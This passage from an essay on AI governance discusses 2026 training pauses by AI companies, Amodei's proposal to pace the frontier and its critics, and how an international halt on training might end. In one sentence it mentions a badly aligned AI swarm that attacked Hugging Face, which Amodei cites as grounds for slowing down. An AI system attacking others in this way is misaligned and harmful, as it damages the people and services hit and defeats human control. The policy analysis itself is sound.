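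Competitors kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac, and Bloomberg reported a test model from DeepSeek on 21 August. Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

OpenAI and Anthropic were tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' index on 7 September, at 53 points each. By the end of the month, Anthropic led with 58, although it had paused some of its training that summer. Companies prepare releases months in advance, so a rival's launch in September reflects work done before most of these pauses began and isn't evidence that rivals overtake companies that pause.

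The pauses were also too short to have a measurable effect. At 15 points a year, a company that made no progress for two weeks would fall about 0.6 points behind, far too little to show up reliably on a benchmark. The companies also paused only certain kinds of training and continued other work, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Other leading companies could also train whatever they liked during the pauses, so the frontier kept advancing and followers still had new models to distill, which they wouldn't have in a real halt. The pauses couldn't test whether governments would leave a treaty, because none existed. They do show that a company can stop some training without waiting for its competitors, at least for a few weeks.

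### The dispute over pacing

In September, Amodei made the best-known proposal for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He wants outside evaluators working inside the companies, then an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the rate of progress, and finally coordination with governments such as China's. He calls this pacing and stresses that it doesn't mean halting training.

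Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the American lead, so the plan works only if China slows as well. According to Kumari, Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how much democracies can slow down on their own. He therefore also wants measures against China. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) quotes him as claiming that these could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the quotation matches the rest of his argument.

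Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in the same article, says it is contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress. This is a fair objection to the third step, because measures that protect the leader from catch-up make it safer for the United States to slow down alone but probably make China less willing to join it. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher who used to work with Amodei, says technology companies have short-term incentives to make AI look more dangerous than it is.

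Critics in the West disagree with him for different reasons:

- Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reads the situation as one in which pacing need not cost the West its lead, because China is too far behind. But most measurements of the lag are in months, which is too little for a long slowdown.
- Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a slowdown that keeps every company in its place would suit the winner.
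- Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. If so, governments would also struggle to tell when a follower had caught up, and might leave a treaty over a misleading benchmark.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks pacing is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026), he argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He wants an immediate pause to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation. If China still insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

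The United States could therefore bargain with its lead. It would risk a few months of that lead for the chance of a treaty, and could resume training before China overtook it. But negotiations usually take longer than six months, so the United States would probably have to resume before they ended. A visible deadline like that would give China a reason to stall.

In his second essay, which Lifland quotes, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because AI has great benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves among Amodei's principles for new laws. Such a limit might restrain the leaders more than the followers, since the leaders can run the most capable AI researchers.

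More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. IFP recommends that the United States and China use their official talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. If the verification methods existed before a halt, the two governments would use up less of the lead on months of negotiation.

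### When the halt ends

Scher and colleagues set no end date for their halt and would lift it once the danger had passed. The conditions might include years of proven success in alignment research, broad agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Development would then resume in a single project under global monitoring.

If the halt ended in disagreement instead, catch-up would make the restart more dangerous. Before the halt, the American companies had a few months' lead that they could, in principle, use for safety work. Afterwards, several countries might start from almost the same level, and each would fear that any delay would put it behind.

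After the halt, the leader's chips would help it rebuild some of its lead. If it again gained 15 points a year and a follower with fewer chips gained 8, the leader would regain an 8-point lead in about 14 months. The first year would be the most dangerous, because no developer could risk being much slower than the others.

Everyone would also restart with more hardware, because the draft lets monitored factories keep making chips. If the world's stock doubled every two years, it would be 32 times larger after ten years. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes 100,000 H100s about 58 days, and 32 times as many would finish it in less than two days. Models could therefore advance several generations within weeks of the cap's removal, before anyone had tested the generations in between. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production during the halt. But the leader would then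 give up part of the advantage that made the loss of its models easier to accept.

If a halt had a fixed end date, members would start racing before it ended, storing chips, collecting training data and planning large runs in the final year, much as developers would rush to finish models before a halt began. Ending the halt only when agreed conditions are met avoids a known date, but it gives members that expect to do well in a new race a reason to say the conditions have been met.

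Governments could instead raise the cap in small steps, with inspections and safety tests between them. Followers would catch up with each new level while the leader waited for permission to go further, so the leader would have to accept a permanently small lead. Other proposals avoid a race between countries by giving the largest runs to a joint laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, would let only an international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban everyone from going beyond 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from their proposed audits. A joint project would make it much less important which countries had been ahead, but each member would need to be confident that no other was using the results to train a better model of its own at home.
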